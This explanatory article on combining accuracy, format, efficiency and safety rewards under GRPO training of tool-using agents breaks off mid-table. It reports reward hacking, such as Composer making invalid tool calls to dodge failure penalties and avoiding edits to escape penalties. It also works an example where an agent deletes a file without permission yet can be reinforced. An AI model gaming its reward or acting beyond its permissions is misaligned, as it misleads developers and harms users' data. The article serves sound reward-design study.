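# Combining accuracy, format, efficiency and safety rewards with fixed weights when training language-model agents

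## How a language-model agent is trained on a single number

A language-model agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it call tools, such as a web search or a command that reads a file, and returns the results to it as text. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually has to reflect several goals. A developer wants the agent to find the right answer, present it in a format that other software can read, use few tool calls, and avoid causing damage. Developers commonly score each goal separately, multiply each score by a fixed weight, and add the results into a single number, which is the only score the training algorithm uses.

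### Rollouts

A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at a task, with all its tool calls and its final answer. *PACT* (2026), a paper on agents that use tools over many turns, treats a rollout as a series of turns followed by a final answer:

$$\text{rollout} = (\text{turn}_1, \dots, \text{turn}_T, \text{answer}), \qquad \text{turn}_t = (u_t, a_t, o_t)$$

At turn $t$, the model produces reasoning $u_t$ and a tool call $a_t$. The environment, which is the software that runs the tool, returns an observation $o_t$, and the model reads it before the next turn. After the last turn, $T$, the model gives its final answer, and the whole sequence gets one scalar reward.

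Hugging Face, whose open-source library TRL implements this kind of training, gives a small example in *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*. A model learns to play Wordle, a game that gives the player six tries to guess a five-letter word. The model writes each guess as a tool call. The trainer parses and runs the call, appends the letter-by-letter feedback to the text so far, and has the model generate again, until the model stops calling the tool or the text reaches a length limit. Only then does the reward function run, and it returns a single number for the whole sequence of guesses, feedback and reasoning, 1.0 for a win and 0.0 for anything else.

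### How a score changes the model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the model's part of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. This product excludes tool results because the model did not write them, and Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* masks them when it computes the update.

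Training changes the model's internal parameters, written $\theta$, so that these probabilities shift. The simplest rule for doing so is REINFORCE, which Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for TRL's trainer, gives in this form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, R(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the entire rollout, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that rollout. Moving the parameters a little in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ makes the rollout more probable. The reward $R(x,y)$ only multiplies this gradient. A large positive reward produces a long step in that direction, a small positive one produces a short step, and a negative one produces a step in the opposite direction.

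The update needs one number per rollout because each rollout supplies one gradient direction, which needs one coefficient. Someone must therefore decide how to combine the accuracy, format, efficiency and safety scores into a single number. More elaborate methods keep the same structure. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) puts several common training methods into a single formula, in which they differ in where the data come from, how the reward is produced, and how the algorithm turns the reward into the gradient's coefficient.

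### The group and the advantage

Raw rewards work poorly as coefficients in REINFORCE. If every rollout scores between 0.4 and 1.5, all the coefficients are positive, so REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every rollout it samples, including the bad ones. Good rollouts gain on bad ones only because they are pushed up more. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward the model usually gets on the task.

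An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to supply the baseline, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need the second network. The trainer samples a group of rollouts for the same task and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, TRL's default is 8, and the Wordle example uses 4.

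The advantage of a rollout is how much better or worse it scored than its group. GRPO computes it by taking the rollout's reward, subtracting the mean reward of the group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}, \qquad \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. The advantage takes the place of $R(x,y)$ as the coefficient. Rollouts above the group's average get a positive advantage and become more likely; rollouts below it become less likely. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, as *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) notes in its account of agent training, so GRPO never concludes that a whole group was good or that a whole group was bad. If every rollout earns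 the same reward, every numerator is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing from that task. (TRL adds 0.0001 to the denominator, which avoids a division by zero in that case.)

GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. It divides each token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. Once this ratio leaves a set range, 0.8 to 1.2 by default in TRL, moving it further out no longer improves the objective. The direction of the update still depends on the sign of the advantage.

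### Several terms in one sum

Nothing so far says where the reward comes from. In the simplest case it is a single check. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) defines the reward of its search agent by whether the final answer matches the known correct one. With several reward terms, each a separately computed score of the rollout, the usual total is the weighted sum

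$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the terms and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are weights that the developer picks before training and then leaves alone. Another name for this is linear scalarisation, because it turns a list of values into one value (a scalar) by a linear formula. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) has about the plainest example from a real agent: 0.1 times a format score plus 0.9 times an answer score. In TRL, a developer who sets no weights gets 1.0 for every term.

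Developers of language models combined reward terms before reasoning models existed. *DeepSeekMath* describes the standard approach with PPO, which was to combine the score from a reward model with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. Developers of early reasoning models added a format term to an accuracy term. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the AI company DeepSeek, describes the best-known of these models. In this training, the models wrote long solutions to mathematics and coding problems and did not act as agents with tools. For the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek added two terms with equal weight. The accuracy term checked the final answer, and the format term checked that the model had put its reasoning between a specified pair of tags. With this reward and 16 sampled answers per question, the model's score on AIME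 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek later added terms for faults that accuracy did not cover. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the next model the company added a term equal to the share of words in the target language. DeepSeek's tests found that this term reduced performance slightly, but the company kept it because people preferred the more readable output. A weighted sum is meant to manage this kind of trade-off. Terms for helpfulness and safety came in a later training stage, but DeepSeek scored each general query on only one of them, depending on which dataset the query belonged to, so no query's total included both.

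Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *GDPO* that as models became more capable, users came to expect efficient and safe behaviour as well as correct answers, so developers added rewards for these. Agents also need separate checks for a mechanical reason. A tool call with a syntax error does not run, so developers need to check whether an agent writes valid calls as well as whether it reaches the right answer.

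*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out that a weighted linear combination of rewards is always equivalent to some single reward function, so it has no theoretical advantage over writing that function directly. In practice, four small scoring rules for accuracy, format, efficiency and safety are easier to write than one rule that has to weigh a wrong answer against a deleted file.

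Any reward, single or summed, is open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists a case in which models produced repetitive text because their reward depended on the length of their answers.

DeepSeek used fixed rules to score reasoning tasks because it had observed that neural reward models (networks trained to predict a quality score) are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Where it needed learned preference scores, it used them only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage.

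### Four rollouts, worked through

Suppose an agent has access to a folder of documents and is asked a question that one of them answers. The trainer samples a group of four rollouts. The procedure is the ordinary one, but the numbers are invented. Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and format is 1 if the output is correctly formatted and 0 if not. Efficiency is 1 minus a tenth of the number of tool calls. Safety is −1 if something unsafe happened and 0 otherwise.

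| Rollout | What happened | Accuracy | Format | Efficiency | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right answer, 2 calls | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | Right answer in a broken layout, 6 calls | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | Wrong answer, 1 call | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | Right answer, 3 calls, one of which deleted a file without permission | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | −1 |

Before any weighting, these rows have very little order. A is at least as good as B on every term, and at least as good as D. For the other four pairs, each rollout wins somewhere: C made fewer calls than A, B did no damage where D did, and so on. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) states the general point about whole policies, meaning ways of behaving. A single value puts any two of them in order, while a list of values gives only a partial ordering, and completing it takes extra information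 about priorities. The weights supply that information. Let them be 1.0 for accuracy, 0.2 for format, 0.3 for efficiency and 0.5 for safety. The totals are then:

- A: 1.0 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.44
- B: 1.0 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.12
- C: 1.0 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.47
- D: 1.0 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.91

The next step is to calculate the advantages. The four totals add up to 3.94, so the group's mean is 0.985. The squared distances from that mean add up to 0.4961. Dividing by three, one less than the number of rollouts, gives a variance of 0.1654 and a standard deviation of about 0.407.

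| Rollout | Total | Total minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.44 | 0.455 | 1.12 |
| B | 1.12 | 0.135 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.47 | −0.515 | −1.27 |
| D | 0.91 | −0.075 | −0.18 |

(Dividing by three gives the sample standard deviation. The published GRPO formula says only "std", but Liu and colleagues get advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071 for two rollouts that scored 0 and 1, and only the sample form produces those values. Dividing by four instead would make every advantage here about 15% larger and leave the order as it is.)

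Training now makes A much more likely and B somewhat more likely, despite B's broken layout. It makes C and D less likely. D, which deleted a file, ranks above C, whose worst fault was a wrong answer, so training pushes against C about seven times as strongly as against D. This ranking follows from the weights. A right answer adds 1.0 and an unsafe act subtracts 0.5, so an agent that gets the right answer through an unsafe act still gains 0.5 on those two terms.

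Even the sign of D's advantage depends on the other rollouts in the group. If a second copy of C replaced B, the group's mean would fall to about 0.82, below D's total. D's advantage would rise from −0.18 to about +0.19, and training would make D, the rollout with the deletion, more likely instead of less likely.

In its basic form, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in a rollout, though the DeepSeekMath team also tried scoring each reasoning step separately. *TRACE* (2026) notes that, for agents, this kind of advantage can be used to rank a successful attempt above failed ones, but not to distinguish the useful tool calls in an attempt from the redundant or harmful ones. Rollout D contains two harmless calls, one deletion and a correct answer, and the update applies the same −0.18 to all of them.

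## Computing accuracy, format, efficiency and safety separately

The four-rollout example above gave the scores, but in real training a developer writes a separate program for each reward term that reads the finished rollout and returns a number. A mistake in one of these programs misdirects the agent, whatever the term's weight.

### Accuracy

The simplest accuracy term compares the agent's final answer with a known correct one and returns 1 or 0. The sample code in Alibaba Cloud's *强化学习开发指南*, a Chinese-language developer guide to training agents by reinforcement learning, returns 1.0 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the agent's last message, so a message that lists every plausible answer would also score 1.0. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* advises developers to make tasks hard to guess, because a lucky guess can earn the reward for bad reasoning. In its own worked example,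 however, the model labels each security question "yes", "no" or "needs review", so a random pick is right a third of the time.

For code, the usual scorer is a test suite. Liu and colleagues used the fraction of tests passed:

$$r_{\text{pass}} = \frac{\text{number of tests passed}}{\text{total number of tests}}$$

*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), which trains an agent to repair software, uses an all-or-nothing score instead of the fraction of tests passed. A patch earns 1 only if it passes both the tests that failed before the repair and the tests that already passed, which check that the repair broke nothing else. A fraction would work badly there because a patch that changes nothing would get credit for every test that already passed. For programs written from scratch, the fraction has an advantage because it can still rank the rollouts in a group where none passes every test.

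Tool calls are harder to score because a call can be partly right. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, compare the calls the model made, $P$, with a set of reference calls, $G$, on three counts. They measure the overlap between the two sets of tool names, the overlap between the parameter names in each matched pair of calls, and the number of parameter values that agree:

$$r_{\text{name}} = \frac{|N_G \cap N_P|}{|N_G \cup N_P|}$$

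$$r_{\text{param}} = \sum_{j} \frac{|K_j \cap K'_j|}{|K_j \cup K'_j|}$$

$$r_{\text{value}} = \sum_{j} \sum_{k \in K_j} \mathbf{1}\big[G_j[k] = P_j[k]\big]$$

Here $N_G$ and $N_P$ are the two sets of tool names, $K_j$ is the set of parameter names in reference call $j$, and $K'_j$ is the set in the model's call paired with it.

The scorer pairs the model's calls with the reference calls in whichever way gives the highest sum, $R_{\max}$. It then divides by the highest sum possible, $S_{\max}$, and stretches the result onto a scale from −3 to 3:

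$$r_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3, \qquad S_{\max} = 1 + |G| + \sum_j |K_j|$$

Suppose the reference is one call to a weather tool with the city set to San Francisco and the unit set to Celsius. Then $S_{\max}$ is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. A call with the right city and the wrong unit gets 3 of the 4 points and scores 1.5. If both values are wrong, the call gets 2 points and scores 0. A call to the right tool with no parameters scores −1.5, and a call to a different tool with unrelated parameters scores −3.

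The "−3" at the end of the formula has no effect under GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant, so a scale from 0 to 6 would train the same model. The width of the scale does affect training. Here it is six points, compared with one point for the format term that Qian and colleagues add to it.

The published formula compares tool names as sets and keeps only the best pairing, so it does not penalize a second call to the same weather tool with a different unit. A model unsure of the unit could call the tool once with each. The method also needs reference calls for every step, so Qian and colleagues split multi-step conversations into single steps. A sensible sequence of calls that differs from the reference therefore loses points. The training did carry over to a question-answering test that scored only the final answer, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved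 from 20.8% to 44.0% and a 7-billion-parameter model from 69.6% to 72.0%.

*MATCH* (2026) contrasts this additive scoring with Tool-N1, which gives only a pass or fail, and with Tool-Zero, which changes how strictly it scores the parts as training goes on.

Some outputs, such as written explanations, have no reference that a program can compare them with, so a second language model can act as judge. In OpenAI's example, a string comparison scores the label, a judge model scores the explanation against a rubric with steps of 0.25, and the total is the average of the two scores. A model under training can exploit a judge's biases. Alibaba Cloud warns that judges favour longer answers and answers from their own model family, and that the order of two answers affects their preference. It recommends a judge from a different family and a coarse scale, 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 100, with an example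 answer to anchor the scores.

### Format

A format term normally returns 1 or 0. In ToolRL it is 1 if the output contains all the required fields (reasoning, tool calls, response to the user) in the right order, and 0 otherwise.

One reason to include a format reward is that without a fixed format, the scorer cannot find the code it is supposed to score, as *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) argues. The paper's task was to complete a single line, but the model tended to keep writing after that line. If the first line was right, all the extra lines shared the reward. The paper therefore added a second, deliberately strict term for length, so that only the tokens that made the prediction got the credit.

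Models don't always learn the format in the first few training steps. On the ToolRL task, Liu and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that produced the correct format only 4.74% of the time. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained on the same task. Their format score stayed near zero while the correctness score rose, and began to climb only after correctness leveled off around steps 25 to 30. They added the two terms with equal weights, so the six-to-one difference in scale may partly explain the delay.

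A format check tests only an output's structure, so an output with every field in place scores 1 even if the contents are nonsense. If the scorer or a judge also rewards appearance, the model can add excessive headings and emoji, which Alibaba Cloud lists among the common forms of reward hacking.

### Efficiency

There is usually some agreement about what a perfect accuracy score means, but not about what a perfect efficiency score means. Developers measure efficiency in tokens, tool calls, turns or seconds, and they disagree about how the penalty should grow as those numbers rise.

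The bluntest version is a limit. In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues gave 1 to any response of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 to anything longer. This term makes no distinction between 4,001 tokens and 8,000, or between 100 and 3,999. *FrogNano* (2026), on a small coding agent, uses a penalty that grows with length. A successful rollout of $n$ tokens earns the full reward up to a free allowance of $N$ tokens, and beyond that

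$$R = 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a logarithm, each doubling costs the same amount, about $0.69\alpha$, whether it is from $N$ to $2N$ or from $2N$ to $4N$. Failed rollouts get zero whatever their length, so the penalty does not discourage a long search on a task the agent has yet to solve.

Cursor, the company behind a widely used AI code editor, has a more elaborate version in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026):

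$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1 - q)}$$

The input $x$ is a weighted combination of thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens in tool outputs, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. The constants $k$ and $q$ shape the curve so that the penalty rises fastest at the start. With invented values of $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the first 8 units of effort add 4 to the penalty, while the 19 units between 80 and 99 add only 2. Cursor reasons that a user notices every wasted step on a quick request but hardly notices one in a task of several hundred tool calls. Under this penalty, the model picked up habits such as making several tool calls in parallel.

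All of these formulas score the whole rollout, but *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* penalizes individual turns. A turn with a tool error gets −0.5, and a response longer than 2,048 tokens can add another −0.5. The trainer caps the turn's combined penalty at −0.25 and adds it to the advantage of the tokens in that turn only, whereas in rollout D the penalty applied to the whole rollout. As a side effect of the cap, a turn with a tool error gets the same penalty whether or not its response was also too long.

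An agent can always save effort by doing less of the job. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with their 4,000-token limit, its length score became nearly perfect within about 100 steps while its correctness dropped. Rewarding more effort can also reduce accuracy. Qian and colleagues rewarded longer reasoning, up to a target length of 512. The reasoning got longer, but accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, fell from 46.20% to 33.23% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 52.98% to 48.89% for a 3-billion-parameter one. Accuracy barely changed for a third model, from the Llama family. The smallest model almost stopped recognising when none of the available tools was relevant, and its score on that part of the test fell from 56.44% to 4.52%.

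### Safety

Safety is the hardest of the four to score, and worked examples are scarce. Alibaba Cloud gives one that combines two checks. The first, weighted 0.7, scores 0 if the text contains "hack", "exploit" or "attack" and 1 otherwise. The second, weighted 0.3, scores 0.5 if the text begins with "I cannot" and 1 otherwise, which makes refusing score slightly lower than answering. A refusal that begins with "I cannot" and contains none of the three words gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

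This is demonstration code, and its word filter would wrongly fail an answer about a heart attack or a hackathon. It also checks the first message in the conversation instead of the agent's reply. In an ordinary rollout, that message is part of the prompt, which is the same for every rollout in the group. The term would then give all of them the same score, and the agent would learn nothing from it.

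The more serious limitation of checking an agent's text is that its actions can cause harm even when the text is harmless. Rollout D deleted a file without permission, and its wording could have been unobjectionable. A better check looks at what the agent did. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* comes closer to this by applying an extra penalty to the whole rollout when the agent's responses contain one of a set of predefined command-rejection messages. According to *MATCH*, a system called AutoTIR includes tool misuse in its reward alongside correctness and format. Neither approach covers every kind of harm, and a checker can only penalise the kinds that someone has listed.

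### Rollouts that get no score

Sometimes a scorer can't return a number, for example because the judge timed out or the tool call made no sense. How the trainer handles these cases is part of the reward, even though it rarely appears in the formula.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor originally discarded examples containing an invalid tool call when it trained its Composer model on real users' sessions. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, so it never received the negative reward for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

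In another case, part of the reward was based on the edits Composer made. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Without the change, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

Alibaba Cloud sensibly treats a wrong answer as a valid result with a score of zero, and a network failure or judge timeout as an error that the system should retry. Scoring network failures as zero punishes good rollouts. Any failure that the agent can cause needs a score, because returning error codes for wrong answers makes the system discard hard tasks, and the training set then gets easier and easier.

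### NVIDIA's tool-call verifier

NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification*, a page in the manual for its NeMo Gym toolkit, shows how the separate scores fit together in code. The agent's task is to call a weather tool for a given city, and the prompt tells it to make exactly one call and write nothing else. A function called a verifier then runs three checks, each worth 0 or 1:

- **Correctness**: at least one of the agent's calls matches the expected tool name and arguments.
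- **Valid schema**: the arguments of the first call parse properly and include every required parameter.
- **Format**: the agent made exactly one call and added no text.

Applied to some invented rollouts, the rules give these scores:

| What the agent did | Correctness | Valid schema | Format | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, right city | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One call, right city, plus a friendly sentence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
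| One call, wrong city | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One call, no city | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A call with no city, then a correct call | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No call, only text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier returns these scores in three forms. It returns their sum for GRPO and any other trainer that accepts a single reward, and a dictionary of scores keyed by term name for trainers that handle the terms separately. It also returns each score as its own top-level field, because NeMo Gym's reporting tool averages top-level numbers but not those inside the dictionary.

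The friendly sentence and the wrong city both get a sum of 2, so a trainer that receives only the sum treats them as equally good. The separate fields distinguish them. In NVIDIA's sample report, the average sum is 2.6 out of 3, which many combinations of scores could produce. The separate averages are 0.8 for correctness, 1.0 for valid schema and 0.8 for format. These averages still don't determine how many rollouts were perfect. The share is 80% if the same rollouts failed both correctness and format, and 60% if different rollouts failed each.

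### Three meanings of "independent"

NVIDIA calls these three checks independent, and developers often describe reward terms this way. "Independent" can mean that separate code computes each term, that the trainer awards each term regardless of the others' values, or that the terms are statistically uncorrelated. Terms can have one of these properties without the others.

The weather verifier has separate code for each check and gives the reward for each one regardless of the other results. The scores are still related. A rollout that passes the correctness and format checks must also pass the schema check, because its only call matches a reference call that includes the city.

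*FrogNano* computes its length penalty in separate code, using only the token count, but applies the penalty only to rollouts that solved the task. A rule that makes one reward term depend on another is called a gate.

Correlation comes from the tasks and the agent's behaviour, so rewriting the scoring code does not remove it. Take a question that needs some research, and score efficiency as before, 1 minus a tenth of the number of tool calls:

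| Rollout | Searches | Accuracy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| G | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| H | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

One function reads the answer and another counts the searches, and neither uses the other's result, but the correlation between the two columns is −0.95. The agent has to search to answer a hard question like this one, and each search uses a call, so the two terms partly cancel in the sum. On an easier question the sign could flip. If E and F had been right, and G and H had been wrong after four or five useless searches, the correlation would be +0.95 and the terms would reinforce each other.

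### Five terms in one reward

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, give an unusually complete account of a reward with several terms. They trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to carry out multi-step tasks with 343 tools on 20 simulated services, such as a bank, a calendar and a file system. The services really ran the calls and kept track of the results. No judge model took part. The total is

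$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{validity}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{coverage}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{efficiency}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{name}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{arg}}$$

Validity is the average score of the agent's calls, where each call gets a third of a point for naming a real tool, a third for including the required parameters with suitable types, and a third for running without an error. Coverage is the share of the reference steps that the agent completed in an order consistent with their dependencies. The name term is the share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference solution. Coverage depends only on which arguments a call includes, so the last term, $r_{\text{arg}}$, measures whether their values are right.

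Coverage on its own encourages an agent to make as many calls as possible, since each extra call is another chance to match a step. The efficiency term is there to counter this:

$$r_{\text{efficiency}} = -0.5 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; n_{\text{calls}} - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n_{\text{ref}} + \lceil 0.5\, n_{\text{ref}} \rceil$$

Here $n_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of calls in the reference solution and $B$ is a budget with 50% slack. A task with 4 reference calls has a budget of 6. An agent that makes 9 calls scores −0.25, which lowers the total by 0.0375 after weighting. If the three extra calls helped it complete one more of four steps, coverage adds 0.125, so the two terms together still reward a useful search.

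For tasks with no suitable tool, the reward omits the five terms. The agent gets 1 if it makes no calls and 0 if it makes any.

Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter model without each reward term in turn to find out what that term contributed. They also tried the efficiency term with no slack, so that it penalized every call beyond the reference number. The three tests cover multi-step function calls (BFCL Multi-Turn), conversations with a simulated customer (τ²-bench) and a range of tool-use skills (T-Eval).

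| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| All five terms | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Without tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| Efficiency with no slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

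Removing the efficiency term lowers the three test scores by 5.8 points in total, while keeping it without slack lowers them by 9.3. On this evidence, a badly set efficiency penalty is worse than none. The weights are also a poor guide to importance. Removing the name term, which has a weight of 0.2, lowers the total by 9.2 points, while removing coverage, which has a weight of 0.5, lowers it by only 3.5. This may be because the terms overlap. An agent that calls the right tools with valid arguments will complete many of the reference steps anyway.

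These differences call for some caution. Abdelaziz and colleagues also regenerated the training data with a different teacher model while keeping the same reward, and the same 4-billion-parameter model scored 22.6 on BFCL Multi-Turn instead of 29.0. They describe the teacher results overall as within noise. If a drop of 6.4 points can be noise, so can every smaller drop in that column, and the largest is only 6.6. The gain from the full reward on that test also ranged from 10.2 points for this model to 0.1 for another.

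### Extra terms in deployed agents

Companies that sell agents publish less detail, but several name the terms they add to task success.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists rewards for coding style and communication, along with penalties for poor tool calls, such as creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. Cursor also adds reward terms during training when it sees unwanted behavior. At one stage the model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and at another it almost stopped using any tool except the terminal.

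*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, gives the reward at each step as

$$r_t = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{process}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{speed}} + r_t^{\text{perf}}$$

The reward terms measure the agent's performance on the task, its completion time and its behaviour along the way. Two searches take less time in parallel than in sequence but use the same number of calls, so the speed term encourages the agent to work in parallel, while a term that counted calls would not.

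Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 includes an orchestrator, a model that assigns parts of a task to other agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that the orchestrator is rewarded for task performance, for real speed-up over working in sequence, and for sub-agents that finish their work. Moonshot reduces the weights of the last two terms to zero over the course of training. These terms help the orchestrator discover parallel work early on, and removing them means it is no longer rewarded for launching pointless sub-agents. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the result.

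According to Liu and colleagues' summary, DeepSeek-V3.2 combines rule-based checks of the outcome with a length penalty and a term for keeping to one language. None of these four descriptions includes a separate safety term. The companies may well handle safety at another stage of training, as DeepSeek did with R1.

### What to leave out of the reward

A reward term only makes a behaviour more likely. If ordinary software can guarantee the behaviour, using that software is usually better than adding a reward term, and it leaves one fewer term to weigh against the others.

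Developers can enforce format without a reward term. In OpenAI's security example, the developer supplies a schema that forces the output to be a JSON object (a standard structured text format) with exactly two fields. The reward has no format term, and both graders score only content. The schema requires the label to be text but doesn't restrict it to the three allowed labels, so the accuracy check still has to catch any other label. A parser that accepts an answer in any of several layouts can also reduce the need to train the model to use a particular one.

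Limits on tools can replace part of a safety term. If the agent in the four-rollout example had no permission to delete files, rollout D could not have happened, and nobody would have had to weigh a deleted file against correct answers. Limits on effort are a less complete substitute for a reward term. Abdelaziz and colleagues stop each rollout after 10 turns by the agent, which caps its length but gives the agent no reason to finish in 4. A hard stop also requires a rule for scoring rollouts that reach it. *FrogNano* gives half credit to a rollout that solved the task but ran into a limit.

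The prompt should state any rule that the agent could not reasonably guess. NVIDIA's weather prompt asks for exactly one call and no other text, and the format term checks that the output complies. Without the instruction, a model might never produce such an output, and if every rollout in a group scores zero on a term, the model learns nothing about that term from that group. OpenAI similarly notes that if a model never succeeds at a whole task, training has no successes to reinforce.

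That leaves reward terms for behaviour that software can measure but can't enforce, especially where the right amount depends on the task. A parser can't make an answer correct, for example, and a single fixed limit won't suit both a one-line fix and a week-long migration. Adding more terms doesn't always help, though. Alibaba Cloud suggests at most five, each simple enough for a yes-or-no judgement, and NVIDIA advises developers to keep a single score if pass or fail covers everything they care about.

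## What a fixed weight does and does not control

A fixed weight sets how much a gain in one reward can make up for a loss in another. If accuracy has a weight of 1.0 and format a weight of 0.2, one unit of accuracy is worth five units of format, so an agent that gets a right answer by breaking its layout still gains 0.8 overall. In the four-rollout example, each tool call lowers the efficiency score by 0.1, and efficiency has a weight of 0.3, so each call lowers the total reward by 0.03. A right answer is therefore worth about 33 tool calls, and an unsafe act lowers the reward as much as about 17 calls do. If a developer wouldn't accept a deleted file in exchange for saving 17 calls, the weights are wrong, which is easier to notice when they are converted to tool calls than when they are left as decimals.

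The rate at which one reward trades off against another depends on the scale of each term. ToolRL adds its correctness and format scores without weights, but correctness still counts for up to six times as much as format because its scale is wider.

The rate can also mislead when terms cannot move separately. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained models to write programs with seven terms:

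$$R = 0.05\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{syntax}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{compile}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{run}} + 0.60\,r_{\text{pass}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{structure}} + 0.20\,r_{\text{speed}}$$

A program must have valid syntax to compile, compile to run, and run to pass the tests. Valid syntax has a weight of only 0.05, but if the model fixes a syntax error and the program then passes every test, the reward from those four terms rises by 0.95. The program can also receive up to 0.20 for speed, a reward given only to programs that pass.

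Fixed weights set how much a point on one reward term counts relative to a point on another, and GRPO preserves these ratios exactly within a group of rollouts. It subtracts the same mean from every rollout's total reward and divides by the same standard deviation, so a gap five times as wide as another before normalisation is still five times as wide afterwards. But GRPO learns only from differences between rollouts, and a weight doesn't control how often they differ on a term or by how much.

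### Realised influence

The absolute size of the weights has no effect under GRPO. Multiply all four weights in the example by ten and the totals become 14.4, 11.2, 4.7 and 9.1. The mean and the standard deviation also grow tenfold, and the advantages come out as before. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) states the general rule, which is that multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves its normalised value within the group unchanged. (Some variants of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation, and there a common factor does change the size of the update.)

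Suppose four rollouts are all correct, well formatted and safe, and use 2, 6, 1 and 3 tool calls. Only efficiency varies, so the group-normalized advantages are 0.46, −1.39, 0.93 and 0 whether efficiency has a weight of 0.03, 0.3 or 3. On tasks that the agent always gets right, a small efficiency weight pushes it toward fewer calls as strongly as a large one.

A better guide to a term's effect is its realised influence, which is its weight multiplied by its standard deviation within the group. For the original four rollouts:

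| Term | Weight | Standard deviation | Realised influence |
|---|---|---|---|
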